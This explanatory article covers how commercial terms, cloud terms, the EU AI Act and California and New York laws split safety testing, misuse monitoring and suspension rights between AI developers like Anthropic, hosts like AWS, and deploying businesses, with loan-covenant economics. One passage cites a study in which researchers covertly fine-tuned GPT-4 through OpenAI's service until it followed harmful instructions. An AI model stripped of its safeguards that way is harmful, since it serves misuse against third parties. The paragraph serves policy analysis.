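# How contracts divide safety duties between frontier AI developers and the businesses that deploy their models

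## Developers, deployers and the contracts between them

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Few companies can afford to train one, and those that do, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are called developers. Much of the public encounters their models through deployers, which are other businesses and public bodies that use a model in their own operations or build it into a product. There is often a cloud intermediary between the two, a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft that runs other companies' models on its own computers and charges for access.

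Statutes place some safety duties directly on developers and deployers. Contracts settle much of the rest, including who tests the model, who watches for misuse, and who may or must cut off access when something goes wrong.

### A bank and its assistant

Suppose a bank that trains no models wants an assistant on its website to answer customers' questions about accounts, cards and fees. It already has an account with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Through Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from many developers, it picks Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The bank's programmers write instructions for the model, connect it to the bank's help pages and add a chat window to the website.

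The bank has a contract with Anthropic and another with AWS, even though AWS sends the invoice. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, the page that collects the terms for each model, lists Anthropic as the seller of Claude, whereas AWS itself sells the Qwen models that Alibaba developed. When AWS opened most Bedrock models to all customers by default, as it announced in *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025), Anthropic's models still required a one-time usage form, so the bank gives the first account of what the model is for.

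After that, each company has different information. Anthropic trained the model and knows how it did in safety tests, but it does not normally see what the bank's customers type. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, the technology it supplies to Bedrock and to Google's equivalent, Vertex AI, gives it no access to prompts or answers, except for models it designates as "Covered Models". AWS's Service Terms of May 2026 allow it to tell a model's developer about a customer's use, so long as the information leaves out the content. Such information can include the volume of a customer's use, which Anthropic received notifications about under its terms for Claude on Google's cloud (Anthropic, 2024). Volume is weak evidence of misuse, because a jump in the bank's traffic could come from a fraudster's script or a new advertising campaign.

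The bank knows how the model is used because it wrote the instructions, receives the complaints, and can find out what a customer did after reading an answer.

Whether AWS keeps any of the traffic it carries depends on the model. According to AWS's *Data retention*, it stores nothing by default from requests to Claude Opus 4.8. For the newer Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and AWS staff may review them, because Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access. AWS says it does not currently share this content with model developers. Anthropic's contractual exception for Covered Models permits more than that, because it reserves Anthropic's right to retain and review traffic to those models even when it arrives through a cloud provider.

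The service through which a business uses a model can determine who processes its data. AWS also offers Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic processes the content itself, outside AWS, in a location it chooses. A bank that switched from Bedrock to this service would keep its cloud account and could keep the same model, but its customers' conversations would go to Anthropic.

### Evaluation, monitoring and intervention

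These companies have to divide three kinds of safety duties among themselves. An evaluation duty is an obligation to test a model or product for safety, before or during use. A monitoring duty is an obligation to watch for misuse or misbehaviour while it is in use. An intervention duty is an obligation to restrict, suspend or end access, or to require changes.

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) propose dividing evaluation according to what each party can find out. A laboratory test can show that a model makes false statements, but whether those statements mislead anyone depends on who reads them, in what setting, and how the product presents them. Weidinger and colleagues therefore give developers the main responsibility for testing capabilities, and regard the companies that build applications as best placed to test what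 happens when people use them. Anthropic can test whether Claude will help to write malware, for example, but it falls to the bank to test whether its assistant quotes the wrong fee to a customer in arrears. The proposal is an argument rather than a finding, and it comes from researchers at Google DeepMind, itself a developer, but it is hard to dispute that developers and deployers are able to find out different things.

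The division of duties is less clear when the deployer changes the model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, warns that companies which modify a model can add to its capabilities or damage its safety features. Bedrock lets customers fine-tune some models, which means training them further on the customers' own data, and AWS promises that the original developer cannot access the result. A bank that fine-tuned a model this way would be running a version that the original developer had never tested.

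Each duty has a matching right, and the wording of the two can differ by a single word, "must" or "may". Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* gives the customer, here the bank, a duty to evaluate whether outputs suit its use, including whether a human should review them. Anthropic has the right to ask the bank for information to check compliance, and the bank must cooperate. Anthropic also has the right to suspend the bank's access. It does not break either clause if it never uses these rights.

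An arrangement like this is likely to leave gaps. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, from a workshop in April 2024, sorts safety measures into prevention, detection and response, which are close to the three duties above. It warns that responsibilities can go unmet because the companies differ in their incentives, awareness and control. The workshop was about open models, whose files anyone can download and alter. Partnership on AI contrasts these with closed models, whose providers can monitor use and act on what they see. Claude is a closed model, but the contrast is weaker on Bedrock, where Anthropic can still suspend the bank but has much less information for deciding when it should.

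The powers to intervene also differ in scope. The bank can block one abusive customer. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may suspend the bank's access to one model or to all of Bedrock if the bank breaks the applicable terms or fails to answer AWS's questions. If Anthropic suspends the bank, the assistant stops working for every customer at once.

### The layers of contract

The bank's obligations sit in several documents, most of which it accepts together.

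| Document | Parties | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial terms | Anthropic and the bank | Permission to build a product, responsibility for checking outputs, suspension, liability |
| Usage policy | Same, as part of the commercial terms | Forbidden uses and extra requirements for high-risk ones |
| Service-specific terms | Same | Rules for particular products and routes, including the clouds |
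| Data processing addendum | Same | Handling of personal data |
| Cloud terms | AWS and the bank | Hosting, abuse detection, AWS's own rules on AI use |
| The bank's user terms | The bank and its customers | What a customer may do with the assistant |

Anthropic's commercial terms alone give a misleading picture, because its service-specific terms take priority where the two conflict. The service-specific terms give Anthropic the right to review traffic for Covered Models. This right overrides any earlier promise of zero data retention, under which the developer does not store prompts and outputs after processing a request.

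The bank's customers have not signed anything with Anthropic. A flow-down clause addresses this by requiring the deployer to impose the developer's rules on its own users. Under Anthropic's current terms, "Customer and its Users" may use the service only in compliance with the terms, including the usage policy, and Anthropic may suspend the bank if Anthropic reasonably believes that any user has broken them. The terms do not specify what the bank must tell its customers about forbidden uses. A sensible bank will still copy the relevant prohibitions into its own user terms, because it could lose the service if customers break them.

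The bank's contract with each supplier also binds it to the other's rules. Under its contract with AWS, the bank accepts the model seller's terms when it uses a third-party model on Bedrock, and its contract with Anthropic requires it to follow the cloud provider's policies. Hyland, a business software company, passes both sets of rules on to its own customers in *Additional AI Terms* (2026), a document of a few lines that links to AWS's terms and those of the model sellers. A firm that buys Hyland's software can therefore be bound by the rules of two companies it has never dealt with.

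System cards and model cards look authoritative and help a deployer know what to expect, but by themselves they are not contractually binding. A system card is a developer's published account of a model's capabilities, safety tests and known weaknesses. A model card is usually shorter, like those Google Cloud provides for each outside model it offers. Anthropic lists the documents that make up the parties' "entire understanding", which do not include system cards, and it provides the service "as is". If the assistant proves easier to manipulate than the system card suggested, the bank cannot rely on the card to claim breach of contract.

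A document becomes binding when a contract incorporates it. The AWS Service Terms, for example, require customers to follow AWS's technical documentation, including its developer guides. Two companies negotiating a contract could incorporate a system card in the same way.

### Loose and tight covenants

A covenant is a contractual promise to do or not do something while the contract runs. If one side breaks it, the other side gains rights. A covenant's tightness is how much it constrains the side that made it, which depends on how broad it is, how easily events trigger it, and how much discretion it gives the other side.

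Anthropic has tightened its flow-down clause, which extends the customer's obligations to the customer's users. In May 2024, Anthropic required customers to comply with its terms and acceptable use policy (now called the usage policy) and to "use reasonable efforts to ensure the same" of their users. The March 2024 terms for Google's cloud had the same phrase. The current version drops the reference to reasonable efforts and allows users to use the service only in compliance with the terms and policy. The Bedrock edition of August 18, 2025 already has the newer wording.

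Suppose one of the bank's customers gets the assistant to draft phishing emails. Under the 2024 wording, a bank that had published clear rules and blocked obvious abuse could reply that it had made reasonable efforts, and so would have kept its promise about its users. Under the current wording, that reply doesn't help, because the use itself falls outside the terms, and Anthropic can suspend access if it reasonably believes the use occurred. The current clause also covers the service-specific terms and a policy on supported countries, whereas the older one names only the acceptable use policy. The current commercial terms make the bank responsible for all activity under its account. If a victim of the emails sued Anthropic, the bank would generally have to defend the case and pay any judgment, because it promises to cover Anthropic's losses from certain claims (an indemnity), including claims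 over users who break the usage policy.

Two explanations compete for why a developer would insist on the tighter kind of wording.

One possible reason developers keep broad powers to monitor use and intervene is that neither side knows everything a new model can do until people use it. If so, terms should be tightest for the newest and most capable models and should loosen as experience with them grows.

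The other possible reason is a conflict of interest. The bank gains from every month the assistant stays online, while part of the harm from a fraud or a bad answer falls on Anthropic or third parties. If this is the reason, terms should be strictest for deployers that gain the most from using the model and bear the least of the harm, even if everyone understands the model well.

### Public terms and secret ones

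All the clauses quoted so far are standard terms, which the seller writes, posts on its website and offers to every customer. The seller can also change them. Anthropic, for example, may change its commercial terms on 30 days' notice, and a bank that dislikes the change can leave. Any statement about standard terms needs a date because revisions can come quickly. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, recorded versions of the AWS Service Terms dated August 20 and September 1, 2026.

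A large bank may not accept the standard terms as they stand. Anthropic's documents allow for changes. Prices apply "unless otherwise agreed", both sides can sign amendments, and the documents mention "modified retention commitments" given to some customers. Most negotiated contracts are secret. The standard terms require each side to protect whatever it would reasonably understand to be confidential, which probably includes specially agreed wording. Exceptions include Anthropic's terms for US federal buyers, which the reseller Carahsoft has put online. In that version, a federal agency's obligations under the data addendum extend only to US federal law.

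The secrecy makes it especially hard to choose between the two explanations. The obvious test would be to compare the contracts a cautious bank and a reckless start-up get for the same model, and see whose is tighter. Standard terms cannot show this, because both get the same text. If developers do adjust covenants to the customer, they do it mostly in contracts that outsiders never read, and the few that become public through government purchasing, lawsuits or leaks are not a random sample. We also can't safely assume that the missing contracts are stricter or looser, since a big customer might have negotiated the monitoring away or accepted more of it in exchange for permission to do something riskier. Most of the direct evidence therefore has to come from differences in public terms across developers, models, ways of accessing the same model, and dates.

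## What the law fixes and what it leaves to the contract

Anthropic and the bank can agree on a great deal, but neither can use a contract to escape a duty that a statute places on it. Most of the statutory duties that affect their arrangement come from the EU AI Act, a general law on AI. California and New York have passed narrower laws about developers.

Under the EU AI Act, a provider is a company that develops an AI model or system, or has one developed, and offers it or puts it to use under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority in its professional work. The Act also distinguishes a model, such as Claude, from a system, the product built with it. Anthropic is therefore the provider of a model. The bank is the provider of the assistant it built and also its deployer, since it runs the assistant on its own website. The Act calls a company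 that builds on a model in this way a "downstream provider".

### What a developer owes under the EU AI Act

*Article 53* of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give companies that plan to build on them enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. An annex lists the minimum that providers must include, such as the model's acceptable use policy. The article protects trade secrets, and it exempts free and open-source models unless they pose systemic risk, which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities.

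A developer must record test results in technical documentation that it gives to the authorities on request, but Article 53 does not list them among the information the developer must give the bank. If the developer hasn't published them, the bank has to bargain for them.

This can matter a lot to a company with legal duties of its own. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked through what a company would have to show regulators if it built a tool for ranking job applicants on another company's model. They describe difficulty getting the technical information, both before launch and afterwards. Several of the researchers work for the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, which would benefit from more disclosure, and they analysed a simplified example rather than counting how often developers refuse. But the problem they describe follows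 from the structure of the Act, because the downstream provider is responsible for the finished system while someone else holds part of the evidence.

Besides relying on its contract, a downstream provider can use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) to report a developer that breaks the rules on these models. The Commission keeps complaints confidential but does not accept anonymous ones, so a bank that depends on one developer may hesitate to complain.

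Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, the Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The developer must evaluate the model, deliberately attack it to find weaknesses, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026.

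The contract does not transfer any of this work to the bank. Anthropic can require the bank to report incidents, and those reports may help Anthropic do the work, but Anthropic remains answerable to the Commission.

That suggests a reason for tight covenants besides uncertainty about the model and a conflict of interest. A developer with a legal duty to find and reduce systemic risks needs information from the businesses that use its model and some way to stop them. It might write a strict monitoring clause even if it understood the model well and fully trusted the customer. This makes the public terms harder to interpret, because the newest models are both the most uncertain and the most likely to fall under Article 55.

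The Digital Omnibus on AI, the EU law that amended the Act in 2026, contains a clearer case. It bans systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers a system that can foreseeably and reproducibly make such material if its provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The law's explanatory recitals (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) list usage restrictions and abuse detection among the possible safeguards. A contract clause that forbids such material, backed by monitoring, could therefore form part of a provider's defence to a regulator. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make such material, so accidental output does not count against the deployer.

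### Duties that depend on the use

The heaviest duties on businesses further down the chain apply to high-risk systems. These include AI for hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, as well as AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. An assistant that explains card fees is not high-risk, but an AI system that the bank used to decide which people were creditworthy would be.

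The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer of a high-risk system to follow the provider's instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it runs, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider and the authorities and "suspend the use of that system". This is a duty to intervene that no supplier can waive, whereas Anthropic has only a right to suspend the bank.

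The article also makes the provider's instructions for use binding on the deployer of a high-risk system, even if the contract doesn't mention them. The provider writes these instructions alone. System cards do not bind deployers in this way. A financial institution that complies with the governance rules in EU financial services law counts as having met the monitoring duty.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duties were originally due to apply to stand-alone systems on August 2, 2026, but according to the regulation's recitals, the technical standards and the national bodies that check compliance were late. Until the duties apply, a business that wants its supplier to help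 oversee a hiring tool has to rely mainly on its contract and other laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection.

The Act also divides supervision between national authorities and the AI Office, the Commission's unit for general-purpose models. The AI Office supervises Claude and, with some exceptions, systems from the same corporate group as the model. The bank belongs to a different group, so a national authority would supervise its system.

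### When a deployer becomes a provider

A company that buys a finished AI system takes on the provider's heavier duties under the European Commission's *Article 25* if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. For example, if the bank buys a general office assistant from a software company and starts using it to rank loan applicants, the bank becomes the provider of a high-risk system and the software company stops being its provider.

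The clause on rebranding applies "without prejudice to contractual arrangements" that allocate the obligations otherwise, so the two companies can agree that the original maker will keep doing the provider's work. The clauses on modification and change of purpose lack this wording. A bank that turned the office assistant into a loan-ranking tool could pay the software company to prepare the paperwork, but the bank would still answer to the regulator for it.

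The software company must then help. Since the Omnibus, the article has specified that this help can include technical documentation, warnings about known limitations and ways of failing, and access for testing. But the software company does not have this duty if it has "clearly specified", which it can do in its terms, that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. Cautious sellers therefore have good reason to forbid all high-risk uses, and a buyer who ignores the ban has all the provider's duties but no statutory right to the seller's help.

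Article 25(4) covers the more common case, where a company builds a high-risk system from other companies' parts. The company and each supplier must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. In April 2026, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported a provisional deal among officials in the European Parliament to extend cooperation duties to model providers. The final text adds "AI model" to the list of what a supplier might provide, so a developer such as Anthropic cannot argue that a model falls outside the list.

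The Act requires the agreement to reflect the state of the art and enable the builder to comply, but leaves the details to the parties. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, sees some value in this flexibility but warns that suppliers unsure how much they must disclose may refuse to sell to anyone building a high-risk system. Microsoft, which sells both AI systems and access to other companies' models, was among the companies that supported or contributed to the series in which his paper appeared, though the paper says these companies bear no responsibility for its contents.

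Schnurr also finds cases that the rule fits badly. A business that uses a model through a cloud company may have a contract with the cloud company but none with the developer, unlike the bank, which has both. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with software tools, may call a search engine while it works. The search company may not know that its service has become part of a high-risk system, and it's hard to see when it would sign a contract with the system's provider. The Act exempts many free and open-source components, but a free web service usually has no open-source licence.

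### Model terms and model clauses

The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements. It had not done so by June 2026, when Schnurr still discussed them as something for the future, and developing them remains optional in the consolidated text of July 27, 2026. The amended paragraph on written agreements now names AI models, but the one on model terms still covers only suppliers of "tools, services, components or processes". The Office could treat a model as a component, but whoever drafts the terms will have to decide whether to do so.

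Public bodies have a separate set of EU model contractual clauses for buying AI. A Commission-supported network of public buyers published the current version in March 2025, with a full text for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other systems. The full text turns the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight into the supplier's promises to the buyer. A city that attaches it to a contract today can hold its supplier to those promises before the statutory duties begin. But the clauses are voluntary and do not cover liability, intellectual property or payment. They are also written for a public body buying a complete system, so a bank would have to rewrite them substantially before using them to buy access to a model.

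### One third of the training compute

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that fine-tuning a model makes a company a model provider only in exceptional cases. The Commission's guidelines, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes them, treat the company as the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than one third of the computation used to train the original.

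For a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the threshold is one third of that, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A second AI laboratory that used 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for further training would exceed it. If the original model had taken 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, the threshold would be 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and the same laboratory would stay below it. Developers of closed models often keep their training compute secret. When a company modifying a model with systemic risk cannot find out or estimate the original training compute, the guidelines set the threshold at one third of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

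The bank would come nowhere near the line. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) and each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. If the bank fine-tuned a model of 200 billion parameters on 50 million tokens of customer service transcripts, it would use

6 × (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (5 × 10<sup>7</sup>) = 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP.

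It could repeat the job about 55,000 times before reaching 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. A company that exceeded that threshold would not have to document the whole model from scratch. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, cites a recital under which its documentation should concentrate on the changes.

The compute threshold is easy to apply if you know the numbers, but it measures danger poorly. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung) cites research on cheap ways to improve a finished model. Most of the methods raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training. The paper also cites a study in which researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's service until it followed harmful instructions. In another study, training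 on ordinary, harmless data accidentally weakened a model's safety training. Training on the bank's transcripts could have the same effect, which the compute threshold would not detect.

### Should the law regulate companies that modify models?

Williams and colleagues compare three ways to handle the risk from modified models. Legislators could put duties directly on the companies that modify the models, make the original developers manage the risk, or leave it to voluntary guidance and the ordinary law of negligence.

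If the law placed duties directly on companies that modify models, a regulator could act against one that had made a model dangerous without waiting for the original developer to do so. Well-meaning companies would know their legal obligations, and even a simple duty to register would show regulators who was modifying what. But regulators would struggle to check so many companies. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which allows modifications, grew from more than 1,000 customer organisations to more than 18,000 during 2023. Compliance costs would burden small companies most, and a company that can reach a model only through an online service may not be able to see what its changes have done. In Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari's formal model of regulation, weak rules aimed at the downstream company can also make a product less safe.

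Rules for the original developers would involve fewer companies and build on existing practice. Many developers already monitor customers, limit fine-tuning and forbid attempts to get around safety features, largely through their contracts. A law that required this would make some of the optional measures in those contracts mandatory. Williams and colleagues see drawbacks here too. Developers might ban modification or store conversations for long periods to protect themselves, and the regulator would still have no direct power over the company that did the damage.

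They recommend voluntary guidance now and, where the law already regulates original developers, a duty on those developers to plan for modification. They would add direct duties on companies that modify models only if evidence of harm builds up, and they concede that verified examples are "surprisingly scarce". Even then, the duties would apply only to a company that had knowingly made significant changes to a regulated model's safeguards, or had other reasons to believe that its changes created unacceptable risk. It would have to register and show that the risk was acceptable. This test is much more closely tied to the danger than a count of operations. It works less well for accidental damage, because a bank that doesn't know it has damaged a safeguard has no reason to register.

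### American state laws

The American state laws on frontier models apply only to developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report with its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours for incident reports.

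A bank that uses Claude, or fine-tunes a model on its own transcripts, owes nothing under either law and gains little from them. In California only the attorney general can seek the penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, so the bank cannot sue a developer for ignoring that developer's own framework. If the bank wants that right, it has to get the framework written into its contract. Contracts in the United States therefore have to settle even more of the duties between developer and deployer than contracts in Europe do. Federal agencies have their own procurement clauses.

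### People outside the contract

A contract binds only the people who agree to it. Suppose the phishing emails written with the bank's assistant cost a woman $40,000, and she has never dealt with the bank or Anthropic. She can sue either company for negligence. Anthropic cannot rely on the disclaimer in its terms, because she never accepted them.

The contract matters once the claimant has won, when the bank's indemnity moves the loss from Anthropic to the bank without changing the size of her claim. If the bank is insolvent, the indemnity is worth little and Anthropic bears the loss. A liability cap likewise restricts what the two companies can recover from each other, not what she can recover from them.

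The bank's own customers are in a weaker position because they have accepted its user terms, which can restrict some of their claims as far as consumer law allows.

EU law will soon protect some injured people more directly. The new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product and bars contracts from excluding or limiting the injured person's rights. It covers physical and psychological injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data files, but not money lost to a fraudster, so the woman in the example would still need to prove negligence. Williams and colleagues doubt that such claims can achieve much, since an outsider has little information about how a model works or who modified it, and may be unable to show that a particular company's carelessness caused the harm.

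The table sorts the main duties by how much room the law leaves for a contract.

| Duty | Status | What a contract can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate a systemic-risk model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents | Fixed by EU law for the developer | Make deployers supply information and help |
| Inform companies that build on a model | Fixed minimum under EU law, with an open-source exception | Promise more, such as detailed test results |
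| Publish safety information and report critical incidents | Fixed by California law, and by New York law from 2027, for developers | Give the deployer its own right to enforce the developer's promises |
| Oversee, monitor and, if necessary, suspend a high-risk system | Fixed by EU law for the deployer, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Add support from the supplier |
| Help a buyer that turns a system into a high-risk one | Shaped by EU law, from the same dates | Remove the duty by clearly forbidding the change |
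| Help a company that builds a high-risk system from supplied parts | Shaped by EU law, from the same dates | Set the details in the written agreement the law requires |
| Compensate an injured outsider | Fixed by liability law | Decide which company bears the cost in the end |
| Test an ordinary, low-risk product in its setting | Mostly left to contract | Set the tests and who runs them |
| Let the developer review a deployer's traffic | Mostly left to contract, within data protection law | Set what it may see and for how long |
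| Pass the developer's usage rules on to end users | Left to contract | Require best efforts or full compliance |
| Let the developer suspend a deployer | Mostly left to contract | Set the triggers, the notice and any right to object |

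## Why uncertainty or conflicting interests would tighten a contract

Economists have written little about AI contracts, but they have studied a similar problem in loan contracts for decades. A developer that provides access to a model depends on what the deployer does with it, much as a lender depends on what the borrower does with the money. In both cases, the contract can give the lender or developer information about those decisions and the power to block some of them. The comparison is limited because a lender mostly fears losing its own money, while much of the harm from an AI model can fall on people outside the contract.

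### Why lenders ask for covenants

*On financial contracting* (Smith and Warner, 1979) explains loan covenants as a way to control conflicts of interest between a company's shareholders and its lenders. Once a company has borrowed, a decision that makes its shareholders richer can reduce the value of both the company and its debt.

For example, a company might owe 100 and have a choice between two projects. The safe one returns 110. The risky one returns either 180 or 20 with equal probability, so 100 on average. The shareholders keep whatever remains after repaying the debt, which is 10 from the safe project and 40 on average from the risky one (80 half the time and nothing otherwise). The lender gets 100 from the safe project but only 60 on average from the risky one. The shareholders will choose the risky project, even though it is worth 10 less in total, because the lender bears the loss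 when it fails.

A lender who expects this charges more interest, so the shareholders end up paying for the risk they are tempted to take. They do better if they can promise in advance to avoid the risky project, and a covenant makes that promise enforceable. But somebody has to negotiate and police covenants, and they sometimes block good projects.

Both sides in this example know the odds. A conflict of interest is enough to justify a covenant because the contract can name the project to avoid. Writing a covenant is harder when nobody knows at signing which actions will turn out to be dangerous.

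### An illustration with an AI model

In this example with invented numbers, a deployer runs a product on a developer's model. Continued use is worth 2 in total, and a disaster would cost 100. Each party wants to stop once its expected loss (the chance of a disaster times its share of the damage) exceeds its gain from continuing.

| Party | Gain from continued use | Loss in a disaster | Wants to stop above |
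|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | 1.5 | 10 | 15% |
| Developer | 0.5 | 20 | 2.5% |
| Outsiders | 0 | 70 | 0% |
| Everyone together | 2 | 100 | 2% |

If everyone knows that the chance of a disaster is 1%, use should continue, and both companies want it to. The developer would not exercise an intervention right that let it cut off access.

Suppose the chance of harm still averages 1% but is now uncertain. Nine times in ten, testing will show that it is 0.1%, and one time in ten, that it is 9.1%. In the bad case, the expected loss to everyone is 9.1 and the gain is 2, so stopping saves 7.1. The deployer would carry on, because it gains 1.5 and expects to lose only 0.91. The developer would stop, because it gains 0.5 and expects to lose 1.82. The developer's right to intervene is therefore worth 0.1 × 7.1 = 0.71.

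The uncertainty alone does not produce this value. If the deployer gained the whole 2 and bore the whole 100, it would stop on its own after a bad test, and the developer's right would be worth nothing. The test would still be worth 0.71, because the deployer would otherwise carry on in ignorance.

Moving control to the developer does not always help either. If the developer bore only 5 of the damage, a 9.1% chance of damage would give it an expected loss of 0.455, less than the 0.5 it gains. It would therefore not use its right, and outsiders would stay exposed.

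The two explanations for tight covenants interact. If the parties face only uncertainty, they need to test and share the results. Control needs to move only if their interests also diverge, and then only to someone who would use it. If their interests diverge but there is no uncertainty, a simple ban is enough. For example, if both companies already knew at signing that a certain use carried a 9.1% chance of disaster, the developer could forbid that use outright and would not need discretion to step in later.

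The 0.71 is also unevenly split. Outsiders gain 0.637, the developer gains 0.132, and the deployer loses 0.059, so the two companies together gain only 0.073. If running the monitoring and suspension process cost them 0.1, they would leave it out of the contract, though it is worth seven times that to everyone combined. Two careful companies can therefore agree on terms that are too loose for everyone else. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the general point that contracts allocate losses between provider and deployer but not to the person harmed, and that a party without exposure invests too little in prevention.

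An indemnity can partly replace an intervention right. If the deployer promised to cover the developer's losses, it would bear 30 of the damage and want to stop once the chance of disaster exceeded 5%, so it would stop after a bad test without being told to. But the promise works only if the deployer can pay. A start-up with assets of 3 can lose no more than 3, so even with the indemnity it would carry on up to a 50% chance of disaster. That gives a developer a reason to keep tighter control over customers with little money, even if they are honest.

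### Control that depends on the news

In the illustration, the developer could safely control shutdown from the start, because it would leave a safe model running. But if it earned only 0.01 from continued use, it would shut the product down even at a 0.1% chance of disaster, because its expected loss would be 0.02. That would end use worth 1.9 to everyone, after allowing for possible harm. Permanent developer control can therefore lead to the wrong decision after a good test, just as permanent deployer control does after a bad one. A contract can avoid both mistakes by letting the test result determine who decides.

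Aghion and Bolton (1992), in *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*, study this kind of problem for an entrepreneur with no money and a wealthy investor. An incomplete contract cannot specify what to do in every future situation, so it has to say who will decide. The investor cares only about money, while the entrepreneur also cares about other rewards from the project. Aghion and Bolton ask whether a contract can fully align their goals and, if it can't, who should have control. One of their main results concerns contingent control, in which the right to decide passes between the two sides depending on events.

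A later comment, also titled *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, shows that this result holds only under an additional condition. But Yerramilli (2011) supports the idea with another model, finding that either the investor should always have control or the manager should keep it only if interim performance is good.

Anthropic's right to suspend the bank works a little like this, because control over the assistant passes to Anthropic once it reasonably believes that a user has broken the rules. But Anthropic gets only limited information through Bedrock to base that belief on, so it may suspend a harmless product or miss a dangerous one.

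### Why the side that knows less gets stronger rights

When lenders and borrowers renegotiate covenants after signing, they mostly loosen them, often in return for a fee or a higher interest rate. Lenders almost never pay borrowers to accept new restrictions. If the parties wanted only to avoid the trouble of renegotiating, they would sometimes start with terms that were too loose and tighten them later.

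If both sides had the same information and could renegotiate for free, it would not matter who started with the right to stop use, a result economists call the Coase theorem. In the illustration, a developer without that right could pay the deployer to stop after a bad test. The deployer would accept anything above 0.59, and the developer would pay up to 1.32. The value of 0.71 therefore assumes that the companies cannot make such a deal in time.

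Gârleanu and Zwiebel (2009), in *Design and Renegotiation of Debt Covenants*, attribute the one-way pattern to unequal information. A borrower usually knows more than its lender about how much future decisions could benefit the borrower at the lender's expense. In their model, the less informed lender gets tighter covenants than it would if both sides had the same information.

In Gârleanu and Zwiebel's working draft (2003), a borrower takes a loan and later gets a chance to expand its project. Expansion creates value in good conditions and destroys it in bad ones. Both sides will be able to see the conditions by then, but a court won't, so the contract can only specify who decides. Expansion also shifts some money from the lender to the borrower, perhaps because it makes the debt riskier. The borrower knows the size of this transfer from the start, but the lender must pay to find out. Unless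 they renegotiate, the borrower will always expand if it has the right to decide, and the lender will always refuse if it has that right.

When the borrower and lender have the same information, the decision should go to whichever side would need to renegotiate less often. If conditions are good 75% of the time, that is the borrower. When their information is unequal, a borrower who insists on keeping the decision appears to be planning a large transfer, so the lender charges for the average transfer it expects from such borrowers. A borrower who can make only a small transfer would then overpay. It can avoid this by giving the lender a veto and buying permission to expand later.

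The borrower who is just indifferent between the two options has a transfer x* that satisfies

(average transfer among borrowers at or above x*) − x* = (2p − 1)c,

where p is the probability of good conditions and c is the lender's combined cost of investigating and renegotiating. The left side is the amount this borrower would overpay by keeping the decision. The right side is the extra cost it can expect if it gives the decision away.

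For example, suppose p is 75%, c is 4, and transfers are equally likely to take any value from 0 to 10. The right side is then 2. Borrowers with transfers between 6 and 10 average 8, so the borrower at 6 overpays by 2, and everyone below 6 gives the lender a veto. That is 60% of borrowers, but none would do so if both sides had the same information. Lenders later sell back their veto in 45% of loans (60% × 75%), while borrowers sell their right to expand in only 10% (40% × 25%). If transfers ranged from 0 to 20, lenders would be more uncertain and 80% of borrowers would grant a veto. If they ranged only from 0 to 4, none would.

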